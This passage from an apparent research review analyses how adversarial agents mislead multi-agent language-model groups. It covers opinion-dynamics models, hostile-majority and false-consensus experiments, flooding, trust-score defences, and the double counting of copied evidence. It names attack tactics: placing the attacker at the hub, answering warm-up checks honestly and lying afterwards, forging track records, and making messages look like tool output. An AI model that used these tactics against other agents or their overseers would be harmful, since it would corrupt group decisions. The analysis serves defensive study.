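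The formula depends on m only through the attackers' share of each honest agent's trust, m/(m + n − 1). Two attackers among five honest agents hold one third of that trust. A single attacker whom every honest agent trusts with a weight of one third would have the same effect, so in this model a group of attackers is equivalent to one more persuasive attacker. Adding an attacker does, however, have a different effect from converting an honest agent into one. With γ = 0.2, adding a second attacker raises the honest opinion from 0.44 to 0.57, while converting an honest agent into the second attacker raises it to 0.62. About a quarter of the increase from conversion comes from the lost honest support.

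### How well it fits language-model agents

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four, six or eight agents, each with one attacker that defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers tested six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool suits a request. They first answered alone and then discussed for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option each time. The agents never saw the equation. The researchers fitted its parameters to the reported probabilities afterwards.

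The model fitted the agents' opinions closely, accounting for between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the question set. When the researchers fitted it to the discussion up to round seven and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, it accounted for between 77% and 97%. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model.

These figures probably overstate the theory's accuracy. Opinions usually settled in under ten rounds, so a forecast that nothing changes after round seven might also do well. The agents' instructions also specified how readily they should change their minds, and some versions gave the percentage by which to shift their belief towards a peer's, so agents that follow them will behave rather like a weighted average.

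A better test is whether the model predicts where an attacker does the most harm. In a complete network, every agent reads every other. In a star, the outer agents read only a central agent, the hub, much as in systems where one agent coordinates the rest. The table compares the model's prediction for six agents (γ = 0.2, equal trust) with the share of honest agents that the attacker turned from the right answer to a wrong one. Abedini and colleagues counted only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker.

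| Attacker's position | Predicted average honest opinion | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Complete network | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Outer agent in a star | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The two columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared, and these agree. An attacker at the hub controls everything the outer agents read, so he doesn't need other attackers. Elsewhere he has to compete for trust, and larger groups generally resisted him better, as the formula predicts. Every group had just one attacker, so the experiments don't test the predictions about the number of attackers.

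One pattern in the results contradicts the model's prediction that more agreeable agents are easier to mislead in any network. For GPT-5 mini on the tool questions, making unassertive honest agents highly rather than moderately agreeable raised attack success from 0.64 to 0.87 at the hub but cut it from 0.28 to 0.02 in the complete network. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. In the complete network, an agreeable agent that reads four honest peers and one attacker probably sides with the four. In the linear model, it would keep giving the attacker a fifth of its trust, and the effect would build up each round.

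### A defence that adjusts trust

An attacker's influence depends on its trust weight, so Abedini and colleagues tried to lower that weight. In their method, the system's owner tests the agents on questions with known answers and scores the answer each agent gives before the discussion begins. The owner then attaches a trust score to each agent's messages and tells the agents who read them to follow the most trusted agents rather than the majority.

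They compared three schedules for setting the agents' scores. In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten test questions, and each agent's score is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64. In the periodic version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. The combined version starts with the warm-up and continues with the updates. A "prepared" attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. The table gives attack success, averaged over the three positions and both question sets.

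| Model | No defence | Periodic | Warm-up | Warm-up, prepared attacker | Combined, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The warm-up works very well against an attacker who always lies. Against a prepared attacker, it is far worse than no defence, because the readers have instructions to believe him. The combined version removes most of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse with it than with no defence, and the average over all five is 0.22 in both cases. The prepared attacker is a worst case, since he knows exactly when the warm-up takes place.

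The defence also requires questions with known answers and a stable set of participants. In the periodic version, a newcomer starts with a score of 0.5, so an attacker who registers many accounts could gain a lot of trust before the updates lower their scores. Abedini and colleagues did not test this.

### What linear models leave out

The most important omission from DeGroot's model is that language models bring their own opinions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, gave 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash different starting positions on topics such as Bitcoin and veganism, and let them talk for 80 rounds. The agents converged about as fast as DeGroot's model predicts, but on a different opinion from the one it predicts. Its forecasts of whether they would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time,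 about the rate of random guessing. Groups that began with a large majority in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it. An early majority may therefore be of little use to an attacker if its members later change their minds. This reasoning doesn't apply to false participants who never change theirs.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) ran discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fitted several equations to the results. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which gives some weight to each agent's starting view, did no better than DeGroot's, and that weight never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion, the same for all agents with a given model and topic, cut the error in estimates of the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Probine and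 colleagues warn that this term may also reflect the prompts and the way they scored opinions.

This seems to contradict the close fit that Abedini and colleagues found, but a difference in how the agents got their starting views could explain it. Probine and colleagues assigned the starting views, which often conflicted with the model's own opinion. Abedini and colleagues let honest agents form theirs by answering alone, so the starting view and the model's opinion were largely the same. Fitting an equation to such data cannot reveal whether the agent is drawn back to its starting view or to the model's opinion.

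The effect of flooding depends on the model's own opinion. In the case with five honest agents and one attacker, suppose the pull of 0.2 is towards the model's own view instead of the starting view. If that view is 0, the honest agents still end at 0.44. If the model is undecided, at 0.5, they end at 0.72 even if they all started at 0, so a single attacker succeeds without the help that would otherwise have been needed.

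A model's built-in tendencies can mislead a group even without an attacker. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, asked eight fairly small models how probable various claims were, before and after they read a peer's view. Some moved away from the peer, and some ended outside the range of the two opinions, which a weighted average cannot do. The wording of the peer's message also changed the result. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, populations of four of the eight models came to believe false claims confidently, however the agents were connected. Anchoring agents to their starting views may limit this sort of drift. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), small distortions in how models conveyed opinions grew into a confident wrong consensus among agents that only averaged opinions, but had little effect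 on anchored agents.

Linear models also have no tipping point in how opinions change. In the worked case with γ = 0.2, the first attacker moves the honest opinion by 0.44, the second by 0.13 and the third by 0.06. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, instead found that the probability of an agent reversing its opinion typically follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then steeply once peer pressure reaches a critical range. *Indirect tipping* (2026) describes a similar threshold in populations of 100 to 10,000 agents that already agree on a convention, such as which of two words to use. A committed minority overturns the convention only when it reaches a critical share of the population. Under DeGroot's model, by contrast, one agent that never changes its mind would eventually convert a connected population of any size. For agents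 with little stubbornness, the linear models may therefore overestimate the effect of a single attacker and underestimate the effect of adding more.

A trust weight is assigned to a speaker, so it stays the same whether the speaker gives a good reason or none. But *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that, across 23 language models, stated reasons changed answers more than confident assertion did.

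### Irrelevant arguments

The attackers described so far all promote a false answer. An attacker can also crowd out the arguments that matter with material that supports no answer. Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl (2025) simulated this in *Flooding the Zone*, using ideal reasoners instead of language models.

Each simulation has a claim that is true or false and ten informative pieces of evidence, such as test results. The researchers add between 0 and 90 flood items, which are irrelevant to the claim. Ten agents form a ring in which each has four neighbours, and every item starts with one randomly chosen agent. In each step, every agent sends one of its items, chosen at random, to its neighbours. The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and know how informative each item is, so flood items never mislead them, but passing one on uses up a turn.

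The time until every agent had all ten informative items rose linearly with the number of flood items. With 90 flood items, only about one message in ten is useful, which is much like letting agents speak in only one step out of ten. Hahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they made agents speak less often. They also stopped the simulation after 50 steps, as a deadline would. With more flood items, the agents' beliefs at that point were less accurate and differed more, because agents had received different parts of the evidence.

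More links between agents sped up the exchange, and rearranging the ring into a random network made little difference. Enlarging the group from 10 to 50 agents made flooding more harmful, the opposite of the Friedkin–Johnsen result. In the worked case, every honest agent starts with the right answer, so each new one reduces the attacker's influence. In the simulation, each piece of evidence starts with one agent and has to reach everybody, which takes longer in a larger group. A larger group is probably safer if every agent can inspect the package's code for itself, but it may be easier to flood if the warning signs are scattered among agents that must pool them.

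Filtering helps only partly. An agent can pass on its best evidence, but it doesn't know what evidence the others have, and Hahn and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which sharing only one's strongest evidence polarized groups. The harm would disappear if each agent could send all the evidence in one step. Language-model agents usually send whole answers containing several arguments, so the harm may be smaller in a small debate than the simulation suggests. A limit on how much agents can send is more realistic where they exchange short summaries or read only part of a long record.

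## Experiments on one model reading many opposing answers

In a live debate, changing one answer alters every later message, so when a group ends up wrong it's hard to tell which message caused the error. Many researchers therefore fix what the peers say, show it to a single model and stop after recording its answer. If two runs differ only in how many peers oppose the right answer, that number explains any change in the result. This set-up is closer to judging and synthesis than to debate.

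### Five peers, up to five of them hostile

Ko and colleagues presented their study at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. They gave their representative agent a question and five peers' answers, each with a one-sentence reason. The adversaries all had instructions to defend the same wrong option. All six agents ran on the same model in the main experiment, which the researchers repeated with Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma3 12B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

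The questions came from three benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people. Some passages contain the answer and others don't, in which case the correct reply is "unknown". MMLU-Pro has hard exam questions with ten options each. MetaTool's questions are about whether a request needs an external tool, and which of ten tools suits it. The table gives the representative's accuracy, in per cent, on BBQ's gender questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer.

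| Adversaries among five peers | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma3 12B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 100 | 99 | 96 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 98 |
| 1 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 97 |
| 2 | 91 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 96 | 93 |
| 3 | 78 | 94 | 81 | 61 | 83 | 68 |
| 4 | 61 | 57 | 35 | 17 | 38 | 49 |
| 5 | 30 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 42 |

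Gemma3 12B did worst under unanimous opposition. Its accuracy fell below 10% in every category of BBQ and below 1% in all four subject groups of MMLU-Pro. Random guessing among BBQ's three options would be right a third of the time, so accuracy this low means that Gemma was following its peers.

Ko and colleagues report that accuracy collapses at three adversaries, but on the questions in the table the largest drop came with the fourth. The third adversary lowered the six models' accuracy by about 17 points on average, the fourth by 35 and the fifth by 27. With three adversaries, a program that followed the majority of the peers' votes would be wrong every time, yet GPT-4o was still right on 83% of the questions. One explanation is that the representative's own opinion acts as a sixth vote, so three adversaries only produce a tie and the fourth gives them a majority.

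Where the passage contained the answer, the decline on the gender questions was more even, at 19, 18 and 16 points, and the models ended at 31% instead of 16%. Having the answer in the text clearly helped, but not enough. In one case a witness had seen a man start a fight by throwing a bottle, and three of the five peers claimed that nobody could tell who started it. The representative agreed with them, and when the researchers asked for its reasons, it mentioned that most of the responses took this view. (A model's account of its own reasons isn't always accurate.)

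### Adding opponents without removing allies

Ko and colleagues replaced honest peers with adversaries, so their design mixes the effect of added opposition with that of lost honest support. The first and last rows of the table partly avoid this problem because neither includes an honest peer. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time on its own and 17% of the time with five adversaries, so opposition alone can cause most of the loss in accuracy. However, a representative with peers is told to base its answer on their responses, which may encourage it to defer. The comparison also covers only the extreme case, so it doesn't show how many adversaries it takes to overcome, say, three honest peers who stay.

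*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* reports a cleaner test, in which Hussain and Nielbo added opponents without removing anyone. They asked 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to answer questions alone and then again after reading that either one or four peers had chosen a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the peers' wrong one.

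| Peers' answers | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (hard science) | SimpleQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority with one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

One opponent did between half and two thirds as much damage as four did. The Friedkin–Johnsen model would not predict the extra damage from the other three. Its trust weights add up to 1, so a lone reader moves equally far whether one peer opposes it or four.

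Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses that the model had little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that the model had already kept against one opponent. Four opponents overturned 15% of these on MMLU and 34% on GPQA. This is fairly direct evidence that the number of opponents matters. However, four opponents also state the wrong answer four times, and separating the effect of more sources from the effect of repetition requires experiments with copied evidence.

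One correct peer among the wrong ones reduced switching by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. This seems to conflict with *LLMs Trust Their Own*, where one ally among seven peers made almost no difference on average. Group size may explain part of the gap, since one ally among four peers is a larger share of what the model reads than one among seven. The dissenting peer also has to be correct to help much, since switching barely fell when Hussain and Nielbo broke the unanimity with a second wrong answer instead.

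### Longer and better arguments

Ko and colleagues ran their test of argument length on the two Qwen2.5 models, with one adversary and four honest peers. The effects were largest on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, and the table gives the representative's accuracy on these questions.

| Adversary's argument | 7B, gender | 7B, race | 14B, gender | 14B, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
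| One sentence | 77.2% | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Three sentences | 77.6% | 86.4% | 79.8% | 89.1% |
| Five sentences | 77.1% | 85.3% | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| One paragraph | 75.0% | 83.9% | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| Three paragraphs | 74.0% | 82.7% | 71.9% | 81.2% |

The 14B model's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the adversary's argument grew from about 55 words to about 254. The effect was much smaller elsewhere. The 14B model lost at most 0.2 points when the passage left the answer open. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.7 points when the argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Some of these drops are too small to interpret. The one-point drop in social science, for example, was two questions out of 200.

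Ko and colleagues suggest that a longer argument can be as disruptive as more adversaries. For the 7B model on BBQ, a three-paragraph argument did roughly as much harm as a second adversary in most categories. For the 14B model on the questions in the table, a second adversary with a one-sentence argument did considerably more harm than the longer argument, lowering the score by 16 points on gender and 18 on race. But the second adversary also replaced an honest peer, so this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adding an adversary.

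The quality of an argument can matter more than its length. Ko and colleagues set three adversaries against a Qwen2.5 14B representative on MetaTool's question of whether a request needs a tool. The representative's accuracy was 39% when the adversaries ran on the 7B model and 9% when they ran on the 14B model. Better models wrote only slightly more, typically fewer than ten extra words. Both conditions used three adversaries, so counting hostile messages alone would not reveal the difference.

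### A doctor with four false advisers

Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), in *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, studied what they call collusion, in which several assistants mislead one decision-maker. Their "AI doctor" answered 50 questions about common medicines after reading advice from four assistants. All four were adversaries that recommended the same wrong treatment, citing vague safety concerns and updated protocols. For high blood pressure, the guideline treatment was lisinopril. The assistants recommended hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and the doctor prescribed it.

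The researchers compared three unprotected doctors. One was scripted to adopt the assistants' view whenever more than three of them agreed. The other two were language models that made their own decisions, one told to respect the majority and one without that instruction. The attack succeeded in 100%, 98% and 98% of cases respectively, and the researchers counted every success as a harmful recommendation.

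These figures are less alarming than they look. The 100% follows from the scripted doctor's rule, which four agreeing assistants always satisfy. The 98% for the neutral doctor depends on strict scoring, which counts any departure from the guideline answer as harmful, even in dose or frequency. Bashir and colleagues say that dosage errors were common even when this doctor named the right drug. It might have made many of the same errors without any assistants, but their results table includes only doctors under attack.

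A smaller trial on single questions strengthens this doubt. With two adversaries instead of four, the doctor instructed to respect the majority gave the guideline answer, but the neutral doctor did not. If pressure from the assistants had caused the neutral doctor's failures, we would expect the opposite.

As a defence, Bashir and colleagues added a verifier, an agent that checks the final prescription against clinical guidelines and corrects it if the two differ. It blocked the attack in all 50 cases and brought accuracy to 100%. This result was almost inevitable, because the researchers also took the correct answers from clinical guidelines. The test shows that a reliable reference can override a false consensus, but not how a verifier would handle a case the guidelines don't cover. Bashir and colleagues released the study as a preprint and describe it as an early evaluation.

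### Being told that others have agreed

An attacker might not need many messages if he can convince a model that everyone else has already agreed. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested how this belief affects GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in 2026.

In each trial, the model had to find the correct identifier in a system log by linking three entries scattered among irrelevant ones. In every condition, the prompt began with a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. It then named up to five well-known models as auditors who would check the answer. If it named two or more, it added that they had all agreed on the wrong identifier. The prompt included no messages or reasons from the auditors.

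Shehata and Li embedded this task in 100 texts from each of three benchmarks, GAIA, SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge. They did not score the benchmarks' own tasks, so the results below don't measure, for example, how well the models write software. The table gives the share of trials in which the model found the correct identifier and did not adopt the wrong one.

| Model and background text | No auditor | One, no claim of agreement | Two in agreement | Three in agreement | Five in agreement |
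|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 on GAIA and SWE-bench and about 0.5 on Multi-Challenge, with or without auditors. It adopted the wrong identifier in one of 7,500 trials. Without auditors, the other two models adopted the wrong identifier in at most 2% of trials, so the identifier's presence alone does not explain their errors. When the prompt claimed that two auditors agreed, GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong identifier in 46% to 74% of trials, depending on the background text.

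The accuracy figures combine two kinds of failure: adopting the suggested wrong answer and failing to give the right answer in some other way. On Multi-Challenge, a single auditor that endorsed nothing cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.25, but the model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of those trials. In most of the others, it gave neither that identifier nor the right answer. Such failures are of little use to an attacker who wants a particular wrong decision, but might be enough for one who only wants to disrupt the group.

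The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that two auditors exert more pressure than five, because the groups differed in more than size. Every pair included one auditor of the same brand as the model under test, but some groups of three and five had none. Going from one auditor to two also introduces the claim of agreement.

The mix of auditors and their order both affected the results. With SWE-bench texts, GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 when the prompt listed Claude before two GPT auditors, but 0.40 when it listed Claude between them. It scored 0.29 with five GPT auditors and 0.47 with five Claude auditors. With GAIA texts, however, it scored 0.62 with five GPT auditors and 0.43 with five Claude auditors, so a model does not always defer most to its own brand.

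Shehata and Li also propose a law of decay,

S = S₀ exp(−HL/γ),

where S is the probability that the model keeps to its own conclusion, S₀ is that probability without auditors, H is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resilience and L is the "social load", a weighted sum over the auditors. They assume that lower accuracy means a higher load, and use accuracy to work out which auditors weigh more. The same data therefore can't test whether the law is right.

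The paper's most striking claim is that models often work out the correct answer and then deliberately give the wrong one to please the group. With SWE-bench texts and two auditors, GPT-5.4's written reasoning scored 3.4 out of 5 for citing the relevant log entries, although only 23% of its answers were correct. This suggests that it often identified the relevant evidence. But the score measures citations, not correct conclusions, and provides no evidence of intent. A model might cite the log and still conclude that the auditors had information it had missed.

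That conclusion would be reasonable, since the prompt itself states the agreement as fact. A participant who merely claims that everyone agrees may be less convincing, particularly if the model can read the other participants' messages. Forged participants in a debate try to create the same impression of agreement without such a statement in the prompt. The study therefore measures the effect of a trusted report of consensus, which an attacker would first have to place in the prompt.

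### Whether stronger models resist

Most of the models Ko and colleagues used date from 2024, so their results may not hold for current ones. They did repeat the BBQ test with o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, as the representative. The table compares its accuracy on the race questions with GPT-4o's. The adversaries ran on GPT-4o in both cases.

| Adversaries | GPT-4o, answer in passage | o4-mini, answer in passage | GPT-4o, answer left open | o4-mini, answer left open |
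|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% | 47% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 72% | 24% | 28% |

o4-mini resisted much better than GPT-4o when the passage contained the answer. It did about as badly as GPT-4o when the right reply was "unknown", and worse with three adversaries. Perhaps reasoning helps mainly when the model can find something definite to check its answer against.

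Hussain and Nielbo found a similar limit when they asked their 23 models to reason step by step. On MMLU subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, the models kept 78% of their correct answers when a group unanimously gave a wrong one, up from 71% without step-by-step reasoning. On subjects that mostly require recall, the share barely changed. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or a tool call to work better, because it checks the answer independently of the model's own derivation, but they did not test this.

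A model's size does not reliably predict whether it will give in to opposing answers. In Hussain and Nielbo's study of models from 14 to 70 billion parameters, the number of active parameters did not predict which models gave in on MMLU, though more accurate models tended to switch less often (correlation −0.64). *LLMs Trust Their Own* included smaller models and found that, with seven wrong peers, models of up to 4 billion parameters conformed 28% of the time, compared with 7% for models of at least 27 billion. Each additional peer that gave the correct answer also made the larger models less likely to conform, while the smaller ones mostly kept the wrong answer until the peers supporting it were close to losing their majority.

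Larger models are not always better at resisting the majority. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority 8% of the time, and the much larger Qwen3.6-27B did so 39% of the time. A Llama model gave in 90% of the time. The prompts and question sets differed across models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

A recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance either. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both released in 2026, and without auditors both solved the log task almost perfectly in GAIA and SWE-bench texts. With auditors, one readily accepted the opposing answers and the other almost never did. The study includes only three such models, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from capability, training or how each model treats statements in its prompt.

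In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, the more accurate models resisted wrong peers better, but they also tended to accept fewer correct answers from peers after getting a question wrong alone. Instructions to stand firm had a similar drawback. The most effective published instruction they tested reduced the loss of correct answers to wrong peers by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, but it also reduced the acceptance of correct peer answers by 15.3 points. The consensus in Shehata and Li's experiment was always wrong, so a model could have passed by ignoring its peers completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-perfect record there therefore doesn't show whether it would accept a correction when its peers are right.

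## Experiments on repeated and copied evidence

In the package example, twenty websites carry the same false security audit. Suppose that an audit is right with probability 0.65 and that an agent has no prior view of the package. A single audit then justifies odds of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9 to one, that the package is safe, and the nineteen copies add nothing. An agent that mistook all twenty for independent audits, an error known as double counting, would multiply twenty of these ratios and reach odds of about 240,000 to one. Some recent language models avoid this error almost perfectly when the prompt identifies the source of each report, while others give three matching reports from one source as much weight as three independent reports, or more.

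### Two sources with three reports each

Shao and colleagues tested models on a task whose correct answer can be calculated exactly. A hidden state is either 1 or 0. Two sources each form a reading of it, which may be wrong, and then issue three reports of that reading, which may add further errors. Each report is right with probability 0.65. The researchers set the correlation between the errors in one source's reports at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0 the three reports are independent, and at 1 they always match. In the prompt, the researchers gave the models all the probabilities and the source of each report, and asked how likely the state was to be 1.

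In one of their cases the correlation is 0.3 and both states are equally likely at the start. The first source's reports all say 1, and the second source's say 1, 0 and 1. A source reads the state correctly with probability 0.749, and each report misstates the reading with probability 0.199. If the state is 1, the first source produces its three reports with probability

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387.

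The first term is the probability that the reading is correct and all three reports state it correctly, and the second is the probability that the reading is wrong and all three misstate it. If the state is 0, the two readings swap places and the probability is 0.135. The odds in favour of 1 from the first source are therefore 0.387/0.135, or 2.87 to one. The same calculation for the second source gives 1.86 to one, the same as for a single report. Together they make the odds 5.33 to one, so the correct probability is 0.842.

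A reader who double counts sees five reports for 1 and one against. This net lead of four gives odds of (0.65/0.35)⁴ = 11.9 and a probability of 0.922. A reader who counts only the first report from each source gets odds of 3.45 and a probability of 0.775. The first reader is too confident here, and the second is too cautious because the later reports contain some new information.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Two smaller models did much worse. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table compares the number of independent reports they are worth with the number the smaller models counted them as.

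| Correlation | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.12 |

When the three reports always matched, Haiku still counted them as almost three separate reports. Two older open-weight models did worse on the same cases: Qwen2.5-32B counted them as 3.4 reports and Gemma-3-27B as 5.5. These weights come from an equation that fits the less accurate models only loosely. More than half of Luna's answers repeated the starting probability from the prompt, so it largely ignored evidence of every kind, and its low figures don't mean that it was good at discounting copies.

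The models' settings may explain part of the gap. Opus and Sol reasoned at low effort before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off. Haiku could still write out its working, and this seems to have helped. When Shao and colleagues later told it to give only the answer, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

In a smaller trial with actual copies, the researchers replaced one report with a new report from the same source, a verbatim copy of an earlier report, or a paraphrase of that earlier report. Opus and Sol gave the new report exactly the right extra weight and treated paraphrases like verbatim copies. Haiku also gave new reports more weight than copies, but the difference was too large by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8. However, each copy and paraphrase carried the original report's identifier, so the models did not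 have to recognize copies from the text alone.

### Telling a model to count each source once

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only the earliest report from each source. Shao and colleagues measured how this instruction changed the average squared difference between a model's answer and the correct probability.

| Correlation | Opus, before and after | Haiku, before and after | Luna, before and after |
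|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000 → 0.0441 | 0.0139 → 0.0434 | 0.0789 → 0.0648 |
| 0.3 | 0.0001 → 0.0230 | 0.0185 → 0.0251 | 0.0473 → 0.0451 |
| 0.6 | 0.0000 → 0.0123 | 0.0221 → 0.0126 | 0.0426 → 0.0379 |
| 1 | 0.0000 → 0.0000 | 0.0312 → 0.0010 | 0.0293 → 0.0263 |

Opus followed the instruction precisely, and its answers got worse whenever the later reports contained real information. Sol's results were nearly the same. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse at low correlations but removed almost all of the error at a correlation of 1. Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction but still improved slightly. The instruction therefore works best when the model double counts and the source only repeats itself. When the reports are honest and partly independent, the instruction reduces the accuracy of a model that already weighs them well.

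A milder note said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both over-counting and under-counting. It did almost no harm but helped Haiku little. At a correlation of 1, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.0027, compared with 0.0302 for the strict instruction. Listing the reports under the name of their source made little difference on average.

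The strict instruction is also open to attack because it counts only each source's earliest report, so someone who controls the order of arrival can choose which report counts. Taking the majority of each source's three reports would avoid this. Shao and colleagues calculated that it would also have less than half the error when the reports are independent, but they did not test it on a model.

### Repeated reports and extra speakers

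Most agents don't receive error probabilities with their evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used cases closer to ordinary reading, writing 500 short fictional scenarios about plain facts, such as which cabinet holds a binder. They asked 13 models which of two answers the evidence supports better. Each scenario included the original observation that each message came from, but no formula for combining the evidence.

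One part of the study added apparent support in three steps. First a speaker repeated a report, then a second speaker passed on the same observation instead, and finally the second speaker passed on a separate observation. The table shows how much the models' choices changed at each step, in percentage points, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
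|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

The scenarios have no official right answer, but the first two steps add no evidence, so a shift in choices at those steps is hard to justify. For most models these shifts were small, and the separate observation had a much larger effect. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7, where repetition and the extra speaker moved choices by 27 points in total, as much as the separate observation did. Repeating a report moved GPT-6 Sol's choices in the opposite direction. The model may have treated the repetition as suspicious, but the study did not test this.

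Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve three Qwen models by adding to the prompt a list of the evidence and its origins, followed by a rule that repeated reports of the same evidence are not independent support. Compared with the list alone, the rule raised the effect of a separate observation by 19 to 22 points. But the models didn't become better at ignoring a second speaker who had nothing new to add, which is the ability that matters most against a flood. That speaker's effect was 8.0, 6.6 and 15.6 points with the original prompt, and 8.2, 13.6 and 17.4 points with the list and the rule.

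### Claimed sources

An attacker can also try to make each message more influential by claiming a better source. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a source's track record by giving one source seven correct reports out of eight and its opponent four out of eight, then swapping the records and keeping everything else the same. The swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice in every scenario, a shift of 100 points. The shift was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4, while Qwen3.8-27B did not change.

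The models that ignored the records when choosing an answer still understood them. When asked directly, Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so every time. The rule about weighing evidence, which also mentioned track records, raised the effect of the swap by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models but barely changed it in the 9-billion-parameter model.

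Each track record was presented as fact in the scenario, and the models could not check it. A forged record would therefore probably work just as well as a genuine one, and best on the models that use track records most. GPT-6 Sol's behaviour, though sensible when the records are genuine, is dangerous if the attacker writes them.

The channel a message appears to come through also affects how much weight a model gives it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave models proposed answers to problems the models could also solve alone. In arithmetic, the models gave their own initial view more weight when a user stated a number than when the same number appeared as tool output. If an attacker can make a message look like tool output, a model's initial view will probably protect it less.

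### Why plausible errors do more harm

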